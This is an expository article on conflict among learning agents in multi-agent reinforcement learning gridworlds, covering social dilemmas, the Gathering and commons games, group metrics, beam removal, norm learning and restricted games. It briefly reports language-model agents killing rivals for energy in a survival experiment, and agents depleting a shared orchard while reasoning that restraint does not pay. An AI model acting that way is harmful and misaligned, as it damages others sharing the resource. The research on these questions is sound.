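# Safety shields, restricted actions and protection systems as limits on conflict between learning controllers

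## How learning agents come to attack one another, and four ways to stop them

A controller is a program that repeatedly observes part of a system and sets its inputs, such as the opening of a valve, the output of a generator or the phases of a traffic light. Engineers traditionally write a controller's rules by hand, but in reinforcement learning the program finds them by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. When several such programs share a limited supply, conflict can arise because one program can raise its score by cutting another off. Researchers study this mostly in gridworlds, simulated maps of square cells where the programs compete for food and can often fire a beam that puts a rival out of play. Designers can block such an attack in several ways, but it is harder to measure whether the conflict then stops or continues through moves that are still permitted.

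### Agents, policies and Markov games

Researchers call the learning program an agent. At each step, the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward, which is a number the designer assigns to events such as picking an apple. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action for a given observation. Learning means changing the policy to collect more reward over time.

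A Markov game describes several agents acting at once. It has a set of states, a set of actions $A_i$ for each agent $i$, a transition function that gives the probabilities of the next state from the current state and everyone's actions, and a separate reward function $r_i$ for each agent. In the versions that matter here each agent observes only part of the state. Agent $i$'s long-term payoff from a starting state $s_0$ is

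$$V_i(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_{i,0}+\gamma\,r_{i,1}+\gamma^2\,r_{i,2}+\dots\big]$$

where $r_{i,t}$ is the agent's reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 25 steps away keeps about 78% of its value; with $\gamma=0.9$ it keeps about 7%. Because each reward depends on the actions of all the agents, what one agent does can change what another earns.

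The simplest way to train agents in such a game is independent learning: each agent learns alone and treats the others as part of its environment. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, gave each agent its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates $Q_i(o,a)$, the discounted reward to expect after action $a$ on observation $o$. After each experience, training moves the estimate towards what happened:

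$$Q_i(o,a)\leftarrow Q_i(o,a)+\alpha\left[r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_i(o',a')-Q_i(o,a)\right]$$

Here $o'$ is the next observation and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes takes a random one so that it keeps exploring. The update doesn't refer to other agents, so a rival affects it only through coloured pixels in the observation and a gradual change in which actions earn reward, since the rival is learning too. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) points out that treating co-players as static in this way can hinder coordination. It also means that an agent can learn to attack a rival without any concept of an enemy, if firing the beam is followed by more apples in some situations.

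### From single choices to whole policies

Game theorists have a standard test for when selfish choices hurt everyone. Two players each either cooperate or defect. Write $R$ for the payoff when both cooperate, $P$ when both defect, $S$ for a cooperator who meets a defector, and $T$ for a defector who meets a cooperator. The game is a social dilemma when

1. $R>P$: mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection;
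2. $R>S$: mutual cooperation pays more than being exploited;
3. $2R>T+S$: mutual cooperation pays more than an even chance of exploiting and being exploited;
4. $T>R$ (greed) or $P>S$ (fear), or both.

The Prisoner's Dilemma, with $R=3$, $P=1$, $S=0$ and $T=4$, has both greed and fear. Chicken has only greed and Stag Hunt only fear.

In a gridworld, cooperation is a property of a long run of moves rather than a single action, and it comes in degrees. Leibo and colleagues therefore apply the inequalities to policies. They take a set of cooperating policies and a set of defecting ones, play them against each other in all pairings, and put the average payoffs into the four cells of the payoff matrix. $T$, for instance, becomes the long-term payoff of a defecting policy against a cooperating one. If the inequalities hold from some starting state, the Markov game is a sequential social dilemma.

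A policy counts as cooperating if its behavioural score is below a lower threshold, and as defecting if its score is above an upper one. Policies in between belong to neither set. The result depends heavily on what the score measures.

For more than two players, *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of such games, uses a version that counts cooperators. A player must get more reward when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, and more than when it alone cooperates. Fear means that defecting brings more reward than cooperating when few others cooperate, and greed means that it does so when many others cooperate.

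### The Gathering experiment

Research on learned attacks began with Gathering, one of two games that Leibo and colleagues built to test this definition. Two agents move around a small map and collect apples, each worth a reward of 1. A collected apple grows back after $N_{\text{apple}}$ steps. Each agent has eight actions: four moves, two rotations, standing still, and firing a beam straight ahead. Two hits remove a rival from the game for $N_{\text{tagged}}$ steps. A hit gives the shooter no reward and takes none from the target, so the only benefit of attacking is being able to collect apples without competition while the rival is gone.

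The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a hit removed a rival, and let the agents learn for 40 million steps, in episodes of 1,000 steps. The agents learned to fire more often when apples were scarce or a hit removed the rival for longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When the rate of fire changed with further learning, it almost always rose.

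The payoffs explain why. The team classed frequent shooters as defectors and peaceful agents as cooperators, and found that most of the settings that met the inequalities were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed encourages attack because an agent that removes its rival can take everything. Fear also encourages it, because a peaceful agent facing an attacker never gets any time alone. If the agent retaliates, the two tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone.

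Properties of the agents also affected aggression. Agents with a higher discount factor attacked more, which is consistent with an attack bringing benefits only later. This effect vanished when apples were very abundant, since a single agent could not pick them fast enough to gain from being alone. Agents with a larger store of past experience to train on were less aggressive; the researchers' explanation is that the experience helped them more with dodging than with aiming. Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) wrote in a companion article, *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, that larger neural networks made agents more aggressive at every level of scarcity. The proposed reason is that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. That is plausible, but the experiment varied the size of the network and not the difficulty of aiming. The result also does not support a general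 rule that more capable agents fight more. In Wolfpack, the team's second game, two hunters get more reward by catching prey together, and agents with larger networks cooperated more.

Gathering had two agents with small networks, so it shows that scarcity can lead to attacks but gives little evidence of how often it will. Results for language-model agents are more mixed. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) placed two such agents side by side with little energy and no food on the map, and allowed each to kill the other and take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, two Gemini 2.5 models in 50%, and two Claude models in none. Presenting the same situation as a game cut GPT-4o's rate to 16.7%. These percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per condition, and the models are now old. The agents'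 behaviour also came from earlier training rather than from learning during the trials, but it still differed greatly between models under the same scarcity.

### Beam use is a poor stand-in for aggression

In Gathering, aggressiveness is the number of beam actions divided by the time during which both agents were in play. This measure is easy to compute and fits the game, but it is narrow. It counts shots at empty squares, and it gives a score of zero to an agent that stands in a corridor and keeps its rival from the apples without firing. Leibo and colleagues mention blocking a rival's passage as one form of defection.

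In what follows, aggression means behaviour that gains by reducing another agent's access to a resource, whatever action the agent uses. Studies often use a narrower measure. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) reuses Gathering and again defines a defecting policy as one that frequently tags its rival. It also adds a game of apples and pears in which each agent earns more from one kind of fruit. A defector in that game collects both kinds, including the fruit that is worth more to the other agent, and does not need to tag anyone.

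Over-harvesting can do even more damage. In Commons Harvest, a family of games in which apples regrow faster when other apples remain nearby, Guo and colleagues measure cooperation by the number of apples left on the map. On the open map, a single defector severely cut the other agents' returns, typically by eating the last apple in a patch, after which nothing grew there again.

### Four measures of a group

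Individual rewards are a poor guide to what is happening in such games. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced four group measures that later studies have continued to use. For $N$ agents in an episode of $T$ steps, let $R^i$ be agent $i$'s total reward.

Efficiency is the group's total reward per step:

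$$U=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}R^i}{T}\right]$$

Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality:

$$E=1-\frac{\sum_{i<j}|R^i-R^j|}{N\,(R^1+\dots+R^N)}$$

The sum in the numerator includes each pair of agents once. Equality is 1 when all agents earn the same. With two agents, it is 0.75 if they earn 30 and 10, and 0.5 if one earns all 40.

Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards, where $t^i$ is that average for agent $i$:

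$$S=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}t^i\right]$$

Steady collection through a 1,000-step episode gives a value near 500. A group that strips the map early scores much lower.

Peace is the average number of agents in play, where $k_t$ is the number of agents that are out of the game at step $t$ because of a hit:

$$P=N-\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{k_1+k_2+\dots+k_T}{T}\right]$$

With twelve agents and an average of three out of play, $P$ is 9.

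If a designer deletes the beam, no agent can be out of play, so the peace measure $P$ rises to its maximum whatever the agents do to each other by other means. The beam-use rate also drops to zero, so neither measure is evidence that deleting the beam ended the conflict. Efficiency, equality and sustainability remain informative, but a fall in any of them requires further analysis to establish who took what from whom.

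The measures can also shape behaviour. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write a program for ten agents in Gathering, all running the same code, and revise it over three rounds. When the feedback was only the average reward, one representative program gave each agent a strip of the map but also included a tiered combat routine that chased wounded rivals within eight squares. When the feedback included the four group measures, the model wrote a program that divided the map by walking distance and never fired. Average efficiency barely differed, at 3.47 against 3.53 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.58 against 4.59 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The contrast in combat comes from reading sample programs, and the results table gives no figures for peace.

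### Where a limit can act

Gallego's method changes what the designer tells the program's author, whereas the limits discussed here constrain the agent directly and differ in where they act.

A restriction removes actions from the agent's action set $A_i$, either always or in certain states. A constrained Markov decision process, or constrained MDP, leaves the beam available but changes the learning objective. The agent must maximise its reward while keeping the expected total of a separate cost, such as hits on rivals, under a budget. A shield stands between the policy and the system. It checks each action the policy proposes against a formal safety rule, and blocks or replaces any action that could break the rule. A protection relay acts on physical equipment. It measures electrical quantities such as current and voltage, and disconnects the equipment when they cross set limits, whatever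 the controller has commanded.

All four methods require someone to specify the harm beforehand, as an action, a cost, a rule or a threshold. None of them makes apples less scarce, so an agent that gained by keeping a rival from the apples before a limit was imposed may still gain by doing so afterwards. An agent learning independently will tend to find any permitted way of doing this that increases its reward.

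That outcome is called displacement, meaning that a limit on one harmful behaviour increases another that is still permitted. Harm without attacks is common. When Willis and colleagues trained agents in Commons Harvest, groups of two to four kept the apples growing, while groups of five to seven ate them all and the supply collapsed. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) saw the same problem in much stronger systems. In *OpenSocialJax*, they tested eight language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, in a harvesting game with hidden rules, and every team exhausted the orchard. Claude Opus 5.5's agents made it last much longer than the others did, until they concluded from experience that restraint did not benefit them. One wrote in its notes, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do".

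Neither result shows displacement, because nobody had imposed a limit on the agents. To show displacement, an experimenter has to train agents in the same game with and without the limit, and measure how much access they lose to one another by any means. The limit prevents conflict if this loss falls. If agents stop using the beam but the loss stays the same, they have found another way to inflict it. Perolat and colleagues ran part of this comparison in 2017, when they disabled the beam in their apple-harvesting game and the agents depleted the apples sooner.

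## What changes when the attack action is taken away

Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam in the commons game, which looks much like Gathering but has a different rule for regrowing apples. In Gathering, an apple comes back after a fixed delay no matter how fast the agents pick, whereas in the commons game it comes back only if other apples remain nearby. Agents that pick too fast can therefore destroy the supply for the rest of the episode. A beam that puts a rival out of play also stops that rival from picking, so an attack can protect the apples as well as help the attacker capture them. Removing the attack removes both effects.

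### The commons game

Twelve agents share a map for episodes of 1,000 steps. They have the same eight actions as in Gathering, and each sees 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side. One hit from the five-square-wide beam removes an agent from the game for 25 steps. The hit itself doesn't change either agent's reward, but the shooter loses some time chasing and aiming, and the target loses whatever it would have picked while it was away.

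The chance that an apple reappears on an empty spot at any given step depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| One or two | 0.01 |
| Three or four | 0.05 |
| Five or more | 0.1 |

Suppose an agent picks every new apple from one spot as soon as it appears and leaves the neighbouring apples alone. Over 1,000 steps it gets about 100 apples if the spot has five or more neighbours, about 50 with three or four, and about 10 with one or two. If it picks the neighbours as well, no more apples grow at that spot until the next episode.

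The group therefore does best when everyone leaves some apples unpicked. But an agent that leaves an apple gives up a guaranteed reward of 1, while the faster regrowth benefits any agent nearby. The agent that left the apple may not even get that regrowth, because another agent can take the apple a moment later.

A single agent does not have this problem. When the researchers put one agent alone on a small map, it learned a near-optimal policy, picking steadily without exhausting the supply. The agents were independent deep Q-networks, the same type of learner as in Gathering, so this method can learn restraint when the agent that holds back gets the benefits.

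### Over-harvesting came before fighting

With the full group, training went through three phases. The first, which Perolat and colleagues call naivety, lasted about 900 episodes, and apples stayed plentiful throughout. The agents began by wandering at random and picking whatever apples they came across, which was already close to the best the group would ever do. They found no benefit in firing the beam and quickly stopped using it, so the peace measure rose.

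The agents had learned to head for dense clusters of apples and strip them, and at around episode 900 the supply began to collapse. At the worst point, no apples were left about 500 steps into an episode. Because each agent had become better at harvesting, the group now collected less than half as many apples per episode as it had when the agents moved at random.

Efficiency and sustainability started to recover at around episode 1,500, in the phase the researchers call maturity, as agents learned to fight. Agents first discovered that hitting a rival when apples were very scarce left more for themselves. They then learned to fire in less and less desperate situations, until they were attacking each other even when apples were relatively abundant. Peace fell steadily while efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels.

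The agents were over-harvesting roughly 600 episodes before they began to fight in earnest. They fought in response to a shortage they had already created by permitted means, so deleting the beam would not address the shortage.

### The run without the beam

Perolat and colleagues also trained agents on the same map with the beam disabled. Sustainability ended much lower than with the beam, and the agents often used up the apples before the episode ended.

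The caption to this comparison calls the run without the beam the "conflict-free case". That is true only in the sense that the peace measure stays at its maximum of 12 throughout, which is guaranteed because no agent can leave the game.

The rules do not fix the sustainability result in this way. If agents picked at a steady rate until the apples ran out at step 500, sustainability would be about 250, half the value for steady picking through the whole episode. Sustainability does not measure how many apples the group collected, so a group with a low score could in principle have picked just as many early and then stood idle. That is unlikely here, because a stripped patch yields nothing more, and efficiency fell along with sustainability in the tragedy phase. Still, the reported difference is in how long the apples lasted.

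This is displacement in one sense, because limiting the beam led to more of another harmful behaviour, the exhaustion of a shared supply. But the word also suggests that agents took up over-harvesting as a substitute for attacking, which doesn't fit the training history well. In the run with the beam, agents over-harvested before they had any use for attacking. Without the beam, they probably learned to over-harvest in the same way and then had no means of getting out of it, because the limit had removed attacking, a brutal check on over-harvesting.

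The comparison also doesn't show which agents kept which others from getting apples. When twelve similar agents together pick all the apples on a map, all of them lose, and calling every pick an attack would be odd. An agent comes closer to attacking when it takes the last apple in a patch because a rival would otherwise take it. Distinguishing these cases would require a record of where each agent picked and which apples the others could still reach.

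### Fewer harvesters or defended territory

Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to a smaller active population. Each hit removes an agent for 25 steps, so frequent hits leave fewer harvesters at any moment, and the apples have time to grow back.

Cutting the average number of active agents from 12 to 9 over a 1,000-step episode means losing $3\times1{,}000=3{,}000$ agent-steps. If each hit removes an agent for 25 steps, that takes roughly 120 hits, or about one every eight steps. If the hits were spread evenly, each agent would hit others ten times, be hit ten times, and be out of play for a quarter of the episode.

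Group size matters in Commons Harvest, where only the smaller groups that Willis and colleagues trained kept the apples growing. If attacks help only by reducing the number of active agents, a designer could remove the beam and get the same benefit by running fewer agents. Nine agents without a beam should then do about as well as twelve agents whose attacks leave an average of nine in play.

Hits may also keep rivals out of an area, which would give the shooter the same reason to harvest with restraint that a lone agent has. Perolat and colleagues tested this by letting only one of the twelve agents use the beam. That agent learned to hold a territory. It moved over a smaller part of the map than the others, drove them out with the beam, kept a healthy stock of apples inside its boundary and earned more than they did. The eleven unarmed agents generally harvested without restraint and depleted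 the rest of the map.

The apples survived where the armed agent controlled access and disappeared elsewhere, so territory mattered at least in this run. A drop in the number of active harvesters cannot easily explain the result. To keep one rival out of play on average, a lone shooter needs a hit every 25 steps, or 40 in an episode, and that would still leave ten unarmed agents harvesting. In the main experiment, where every agent could fire, both territory and fewer active harvesters may have contributed. Running nine agents without a beam would help to separate the two effects.

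The run also shows a risk of restricting only some agents. Taking the beam away from eleven agents did not pacify the group, because the twelfth could still attack and used the beam to exclude the others from the best-kept part of the map.

### Walls decide who benefits

Territory is easier to hold when it is walled and has a single entrance. Perolat and colleagues tested this on four more maps, again with twelve agents, all of which could fire. The first map had four walled regions with one entrance each. The second had the same layout, but the apples in one region were packed more densely and so grew back faster. The third gave each region two extra entrances, and the fourth had no interior walls.

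Inequality was greater where agents could more easily keep others out. On the maps with single entrances, the first agent to learn to do this could take most of the rewards for a long time. To see how long this advantage lasted, the researchers tracked the rewards of the agent that did best in the first 1,000 episodes through the rest of training. The other agents eventually caught up when the regions were equally rich, but never did when one region was richer. On the maps with more entrances or no walls, learning first brought no such advantage.

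These results complicate the case for keeping the beam. On an open map it helped the apples last, which benefits the group, but on a walled map it let one agent take most of them. A designer who looked only at sustainability could keep the beam and overlook this monopoly. Removing the beam might make outcomes on the walled maps more equal, or it might leave every agent equally poor. The researchers tested removal only on the open map, so we don't know which would happen.

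### Tagging pays the individual more than it pays the group

The researchers then asked whether an agent would get a higher return by permanently choosing to use the beam or not to use it. They compared a policy that tags with one that does not on a Schelling diagram, a graph introduced by the economist Thomas Schelling for games in which many players face the same two options. The horizontal axis shows the number of players who choose one option, and separate curves show the average return from each.

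After 3,000 episodes of training, taggers earned more than non-taggers regardless of how many of each were in the group. Tagging was therefore the dominant choice, and the only equilibrium was for everyone to tag. But the group's average return was highest with seven non-taggers and five taggers.

Training also changed how agents affected one another. After 500 episodes, one more agent switching from tagging to not tagging lowered every other agent's return. After 3,000 episodes, once there were more than five non-taggers, a further switch helped the remaining taggers and hurt the other non-taggers. The taggers presumably gained from having one fewer rival who could tag them, while the non-taggers had to share the area left to them with one more harvester.

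Read literally, the diagram implies that the group's average would be highest if five agents had the beam and seven did not, though the seven would have little reason to accept this. If everyone keeps the beam, selfish agents all use it, which results in more tagging than is good for the group. Taking it from everyone moves the group past the peak to the opposite end of the diagram, where the average is also below its best.

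The diagram cannot support such precise advice, because the researchers measured its payoffs in groups of taggers and non-taggers that had already finished learning. If a designer removed the beam and let training continue, the agents would adapt, perhaps by harvesting even faster because no one could stop them, or perhaps by spreading out. The run with the beam disabled includes this adaptation, so it is better evidence of what removing the beam would do, even though the diagram has more detail.

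### When the beam works as punishment

So far, agents have fired the beam to get more apples for themselves, and have protected the apples only as a side effect, by reducing the number of harvesters. People use penalties more deliberately, to change how others behave, and some experiments let participants do this.

In Janssen and colleagues' 2010 laboratory work on shared resources, people moved figures around a screen to collect resources and could pay a fee to fine another participant. Perolat and colleagues based their game on this design but replaced the fine with the time-out beam. They argued that a penalty is more realistic when it acts inside the game and not just on the score.

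That substitution changes what deleting the action removes. Someone who pays to fine a rival loses money, and the rival can keep harvesting. The fine brings the payer no resources directly, so its main use is to influence what others do or to get even with them. A time-out uses only a few of the shooter's steps and gets a competitor out of the way. Deleting the fine therefore mostly removes punishment, while deleting the time-out beam removes a means of taking apples and possibly a means of punishment as well.

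Cleanup, a game that Hughes and colleagues introduced in 2018, mixes the two more evenly. Apples grow in an orchard only if agents keep a nearby river clean, but agents earn nothing for cleaning, so each would rather pick apples while others clean. In the version that Gallego uses, an agent loses 1 reward for firing the penalty beam, and an agent that is hit loses 50 and is out of play for 25 steps. An agent could use the beam to punish free-riders or, equally well, to clear the orchard of competitors.

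Hits enforce cooperation when they fall mainly on free-riders, because a target can then avoid them by doing its share. If agents instead fire at whoever is closest to the apples, the target learns at most to stay away from armed agents, not to clean or pick less. Deleting the beam therefore removes enforcement only to the extent that agents were using it against free-riders. Nothing indicates that agents in the commons game singled out over-harvesters, so it would be an overstatement to call their hits enforcement.

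### Learning whom to punish

In an experiment reported in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) kept the beam and tried to change how agents used it.

The researchers gave every agent access to a public record. Each time one agent was in range to fire at another, the record stored what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counted as disapproval and holding fire as approval. From this record each agent trained its own classifier, a neural network $\Psi$ that takes an observation $o$ and estimates the probability that the group would punish the behaviour in view. The agent then received an extra internal reward for punishing in line with the group:

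$$\Omega(o,a)=\begin{cases}+\alpha & \text{if } a \text{ is a hit and } \Psi(o)\ge 0.5\\ -\beta & \text{if } a \text{ is a hit and } \Psi(o)<0.5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the main experiments $\beta$ was twice $\alpha$, so the penalty for an unpopular hit was twice the reward for a popular one. The designers did not specify what counts as bad behaviour. A pattern that arises by chance early in training can become a norm, because agents copy it into their classifiers and then earn reward for enforcing it.

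The tests used two games in which agents need to work and to agree on which work to do. In Allelopathic Harvest, agents can replant berry patches in red, green or blue, and each colour grows faster the more of the map it covers. Half of the agents get double reward from red berries and the other half from green. They all do better if one colour dominates, but they disagree about which, and each would rather eat than plant. The other game is a variant of Cleanup with two types of pollution. Apples grow well only when agents concentrate on removing one type, and cleaning both equally produces no apples.

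Agents take on the colour of the work they did most recently, and eating can turn them grey, so free-riders are easy to spot. A first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. A second hit while the mark lasts removes the target, which also loses 10 points, for another 25 steps. The mark fades after 50 steps without a hit.

The researchers ran 20 training runs of the berry game and 10 of the cleaning game, comparing agents that had the extra reward with otherwise similar agents that lacked it. Groups with the extra reward were better at settling on one colour or one type of pollution, and they earned more in both games, even after subtracting the penalties from hits. The number of hits was about the same in the berry game and higher in the cleaning game, so these gains did not come from less fighting.

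The extra reward changed agents' choice of target. In the berry game, Vinitsky and colleagues compared how likely an agent was to be hit when it had the free-rider's grey colour and when it had the dominant colour. The gap was wider in groups with the extra reward, so an agent had more to gain from switching to the group's preferred work. Two groups can use the beam equally often, even if it mainly serves competition in one and supports cooperation in the other. A designer cannot distinguish these groups by counting hits, and a rule that removes the beam treats them alike.

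Even here, attack and punishment were hard to tell apart. The classifiers quickly became accurate using just one image, and the researchers suggest that the earliest norm was something as simple as hitting an agent that might compete for a visible berry. Enforcement made groups consistent, but they sometimes settled on blue berries, which none of their members preferred.

The classifier method was also fragile. The researchers stopped updating the classifiers after 50 million steps. When updates continued in tests on the cleaning game, the group's return rose sharply early on and then fell. One possible reason is that once agents stop behaving badly, the classifier gets no new examples of bad behavior and loses the ability to identify what to punish. Training each classifier only on the hits that its own agent witnessed still improved on ordinary learning, but by less than training on the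 public record did.

Both groups in the main comparison could use the beam, so the experiment measures the value of directing punishment, not the value of having the beam. Deleting the beam would certainly remove the difference made by the extra reward, which works only through hits. The experiment doesn't test how a group without the beam would compare with ordinary agents that use it to compete, and deletion might well help those agents.

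### Beam use when the action stays available

Three papers from 2026 keep the beam and report how agents used it. They do not test removing it, but they help establish when a designer needs to consider doing so. Beam use fell to almost nothing or rose several times over, depending on what the agents were trying to maximise and whom they played against.

Gallego, whose language models wrote both combative and peaceful programs for Gathering, also tested a simpler program for comparison that walks to the nearest apple and never fires. Ten copies of it achieved an efficiency of 1.29 and an equality of 0.54. The programs that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote with full feedback, which included the four group measures, averaged an efficiency of 4.59 and an equality of 0.97. Apples in Gathering regrow on a timer, so over-harvesting cannot explain the simple program's poor score. A likely cause is that its copies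 chase the same apples, while the better programs divide up the map. It is easy to guarantee that agents never fire, but most of the gain came from deciding where each agent picks apples.

In other work, beam use fell during ordinary training. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to maximise a common objective that gives extra weight to those who are doing badly. If $V_j$ is the return that agent $j$ expects from the start of the episode, a small gain for that agent counts in proportion to

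$$\frac{1}{(\nu+V_j)^{\alpha}}$$

where $\nu$ is a small constant and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the preference for fairness. With $\alpha=1$ and $\nu=0.1$, a gain for an agent that expects 0.9 counts ten times as much as the same gain for an agent that expects 9.9. With $\alpha=0$ everyone counts equally, and the agents simply maximise the group's total.

In Cleanup, the number of beam shots fell throughout training and settled at 50 to 100 per 500-step episode. In Harvest, it approached zero for all but two of the algorithms, and by the end of training the apples lasted for the full 500 steps. Shots also declined under the comparison methods, so the fairness weighting should not get the credit. Those methods also gave agents a stake in the group's reward, which may matter more. Agents with a common objective have little to gain from stripping a patch before a rival does. They can keep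 the apples growing with hardly any hits, which the selfish learners in the commons game did not manage once the beam was removed.

The two studies are only loosely comparable because their maps and learning algorithms differ. A hit in the newer games also only moves its target to a random starting point, so it does little to harm the target or reduce the number of agents harvesting. Still, the comparison suggests that the bad result from deleting the beam depends on leaving the agents' rewards unchanged.

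Beam use rose in experiments by Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*. Their method lets an agent cooperate without seeing the other agent's reward. The agent learns to predict the action $\hat a_j$ with which its partner will respond to its own action $a_i$. It then adds to its usual value estimate $Q_i$ a second one with the roles reversed, multiplied by a weight $w$:

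$$Q^{\text{coop}}=Q_i(s,a_i,a_j)+w\,Q_i(s,\hat a_j,a_i)$$

The added term estimates what the agent would earn in its partner's position, and is used in place of the partner's actual reward. Subtracting the term instead of adding it produces a hostile policy, which is meant to make the partner worse off. One version of the agent switches between the cooperative and hostile policies. It keeps a running total of how far its partner's actions fall short of what a cooperative partner would have done. When the total crosses a threshold, the agent turns hostile for a fixed number of steps, then cooperates again.

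CleanUp-Lite, the test with a beam, is a two-agent version of Cleanup on a four-by-five grid, where an agent can disable a partner within two squares for five rounds. Two cooperative agents playing each other attempted about 11,000 hits over all of training. A cooperative agent paired with a partner that used PPO, a standard learning algorithm, attempted about 31,000, or about 60,000 when it could also switch to its hostile policy. Only about 12,000 of those 60,000 attempts succeeded. The counts varied widely across the five runs in each setting, with a spread of 29,000 around the 60,000 figure.

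The hits in the switching version are a response to poor cooperation, so they come closer to enforcement than anything in the commons game. They seem to have had some effect, since the PPO agent cleaned an average of 189 units of dirt with the switching agent, against 160 with a copy of itself, and the pair's total reward rose from 14 to 16. But the total reward was higher still, at 18, with the partner that always cooperated, even though the PPO agent cleaned no more than usual in that pairing. These averages come from only five runs each and their ranges overlap, so the ranking is uncertain. A plausible reason for it is that an agent that is out of action cannot clean, so each punishment reduces the work it is meant to encourage.

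The word "hit" covers quite different events in these studies, which is one reason to be careful in comparing their counts.

| Study | What a hit does | How beam use changed |
|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | Removes the target for 25 steps | Fell early in training, then rose once apples became scarce |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | Freezes the target for 25 steps; a second hit removes it and costs it 10 points | With the norm reward, about the same in one game and higher in the other |
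| Gallego, in Gathering | Two hits remove the target for 25 steps | Absent from a sample program written with full feedback, present in one written from reward alone |
| Xu and colleagues | Moves the target to a random starting point | Fell during training, in Harvest to near zero for most algorithms |
| Morri and colleagues | Puts the target out of action for five rounds | Rose against a PPO partner, most of all with the switching agent |

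Removing the beam from the commons game also removes a check on over-harvesting. In the version of Harvest that Xu and colleagues used, there would be very little left to remove. In CleanUp-Lite, removing the attack would take away a punishment that appears to make a selfish partner work harder, but the most productive pairing was the one in which the agent never tried to punish.

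## When deleting an action helps a group and when it hurts

When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam in the commons game, the agents could still over-harvest. Disabling it might have helped them if their best remaining move had been less harmful. This is hard to study in a gridworld because nobody can list what every possible policy would earn, but in a game with only a few actions, the whole list fits in a small table.

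### Restricted games

In a normal-form game, each player chooses one action, all at the same time, and a table gives the payoffs. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own action. Selfish learners do not always reach an equilibrium, but if their choices stop changing, an equilibrium is the natural outcome to expect.

Oesterle and Sharon (2023), in *Socially Optimal Non-discriminatory Restrictions for Continuous-Action Games*, define a restricted game as the original game with fewer actions. If $A$ is the full set of actions, a restriction is a subset $R\subseteq A$ that applies to every player. The remaining actions pay what they paid before, but the equilibria can change completely, since players now compare only the actions in $R$. A restricted game may have several equilibria, and the designer cannot choose between them. Oesterle and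 Sharon therefore judge a restriction by its worst one:

$$S(R)=\min_{a\in \mathcal{N}(R)}u(a)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(R)$ is the set of equilibria of the restricted game, and $u(a)$ is the social utility of the joint choice $a$, usually the sum of the players' payoffs.

Deleting an action can help a group only by changing which outcome selfish players reach. It can't raise the highest joint payoff available, because every remaining outcome was already possible. An equilibrium also remains an equilibrium if all the actions used in it survive, since players who couldn't gain by switching before can't gain with fewer options. To improve the worst equilibrium, the designer therefore has to remove at least one action that players use in it.

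### An illustration with three actions

Suppose two controllers draw on the same supply, and each can choose Share, Grab or Attack. The invented numbers below are the payoffs to the controller that chooses the row.

| | Other shares | Other grabs | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Grab | 4 | $g$ | 0 |
| Share | 3 | 0 | 0 |

When $g$ is below 3, Attack gives each controller its highest payoff whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1 each, for a joint payoff of 2. Sharing would give them a joint payoff of 6, but then either could gain by attacking.

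With Attack deleted, Grab gives a higher payoff than Share against both remaining choices, provided $g$ is above 0. Both controllers therefore grab, and their joint payoff is $2g$, which is better than fighting only if $g$ is above 1. If $g$ is 2, they get 4, which is still less than 6. If $g$ is 0.5, they get 1, which is less than they got when they were attacking each other.

A third case changes the Grab row to 2, 0.5, 0 and the Share row to 3, 1, 0. Attack still dominates while it is available, and the joint payoff is still 2. Without Attack, Share is the better reply to either remaining choice, so both players share and the joint payoff is 6.

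Attack has the same payoffs in all three cases, so we cannot tell from the harm it does whether deleting it will help. That depends on which permitted action each controller prefers next and what the group gets when every controller takes it.

If a designer deletes Attack for only one controller, the other keeps attacking, and the restricted one gets 0 whether it grabs or shares. The joint payoff rises from 2 to 3 or 5, so a designer who looked only at the sum would count this as an improvement, even though the attacker gets the whole payoff.

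Deleting an action can hurt the group when that action is the productive one. *RAISE the Bar* (Oesterle, Grams and colleagues, 2024), a study of road traffic, includes two other three-action games that show both effects. In one, deleting the equilibrium action raises the joint payoff from 2 to 4. In the other, two players who use the equilibrium action get 4 each, and deleting it leaves them with 2 each.

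### Closing a road can speed up traffic

The best-known example is a road network that the mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968, in which an extra road makes journeys slower. Suppose ten drivers have the same start and finish and a choice of two routes. One is a narrow road followed by a wide one, and the other is a wide road followed by a narrow one. A wide road always takes 12 minutes, while a narrow road takes one minute for each car that uses it. The drivers split evenly, so every journey takes $5+12=17$ minutes.

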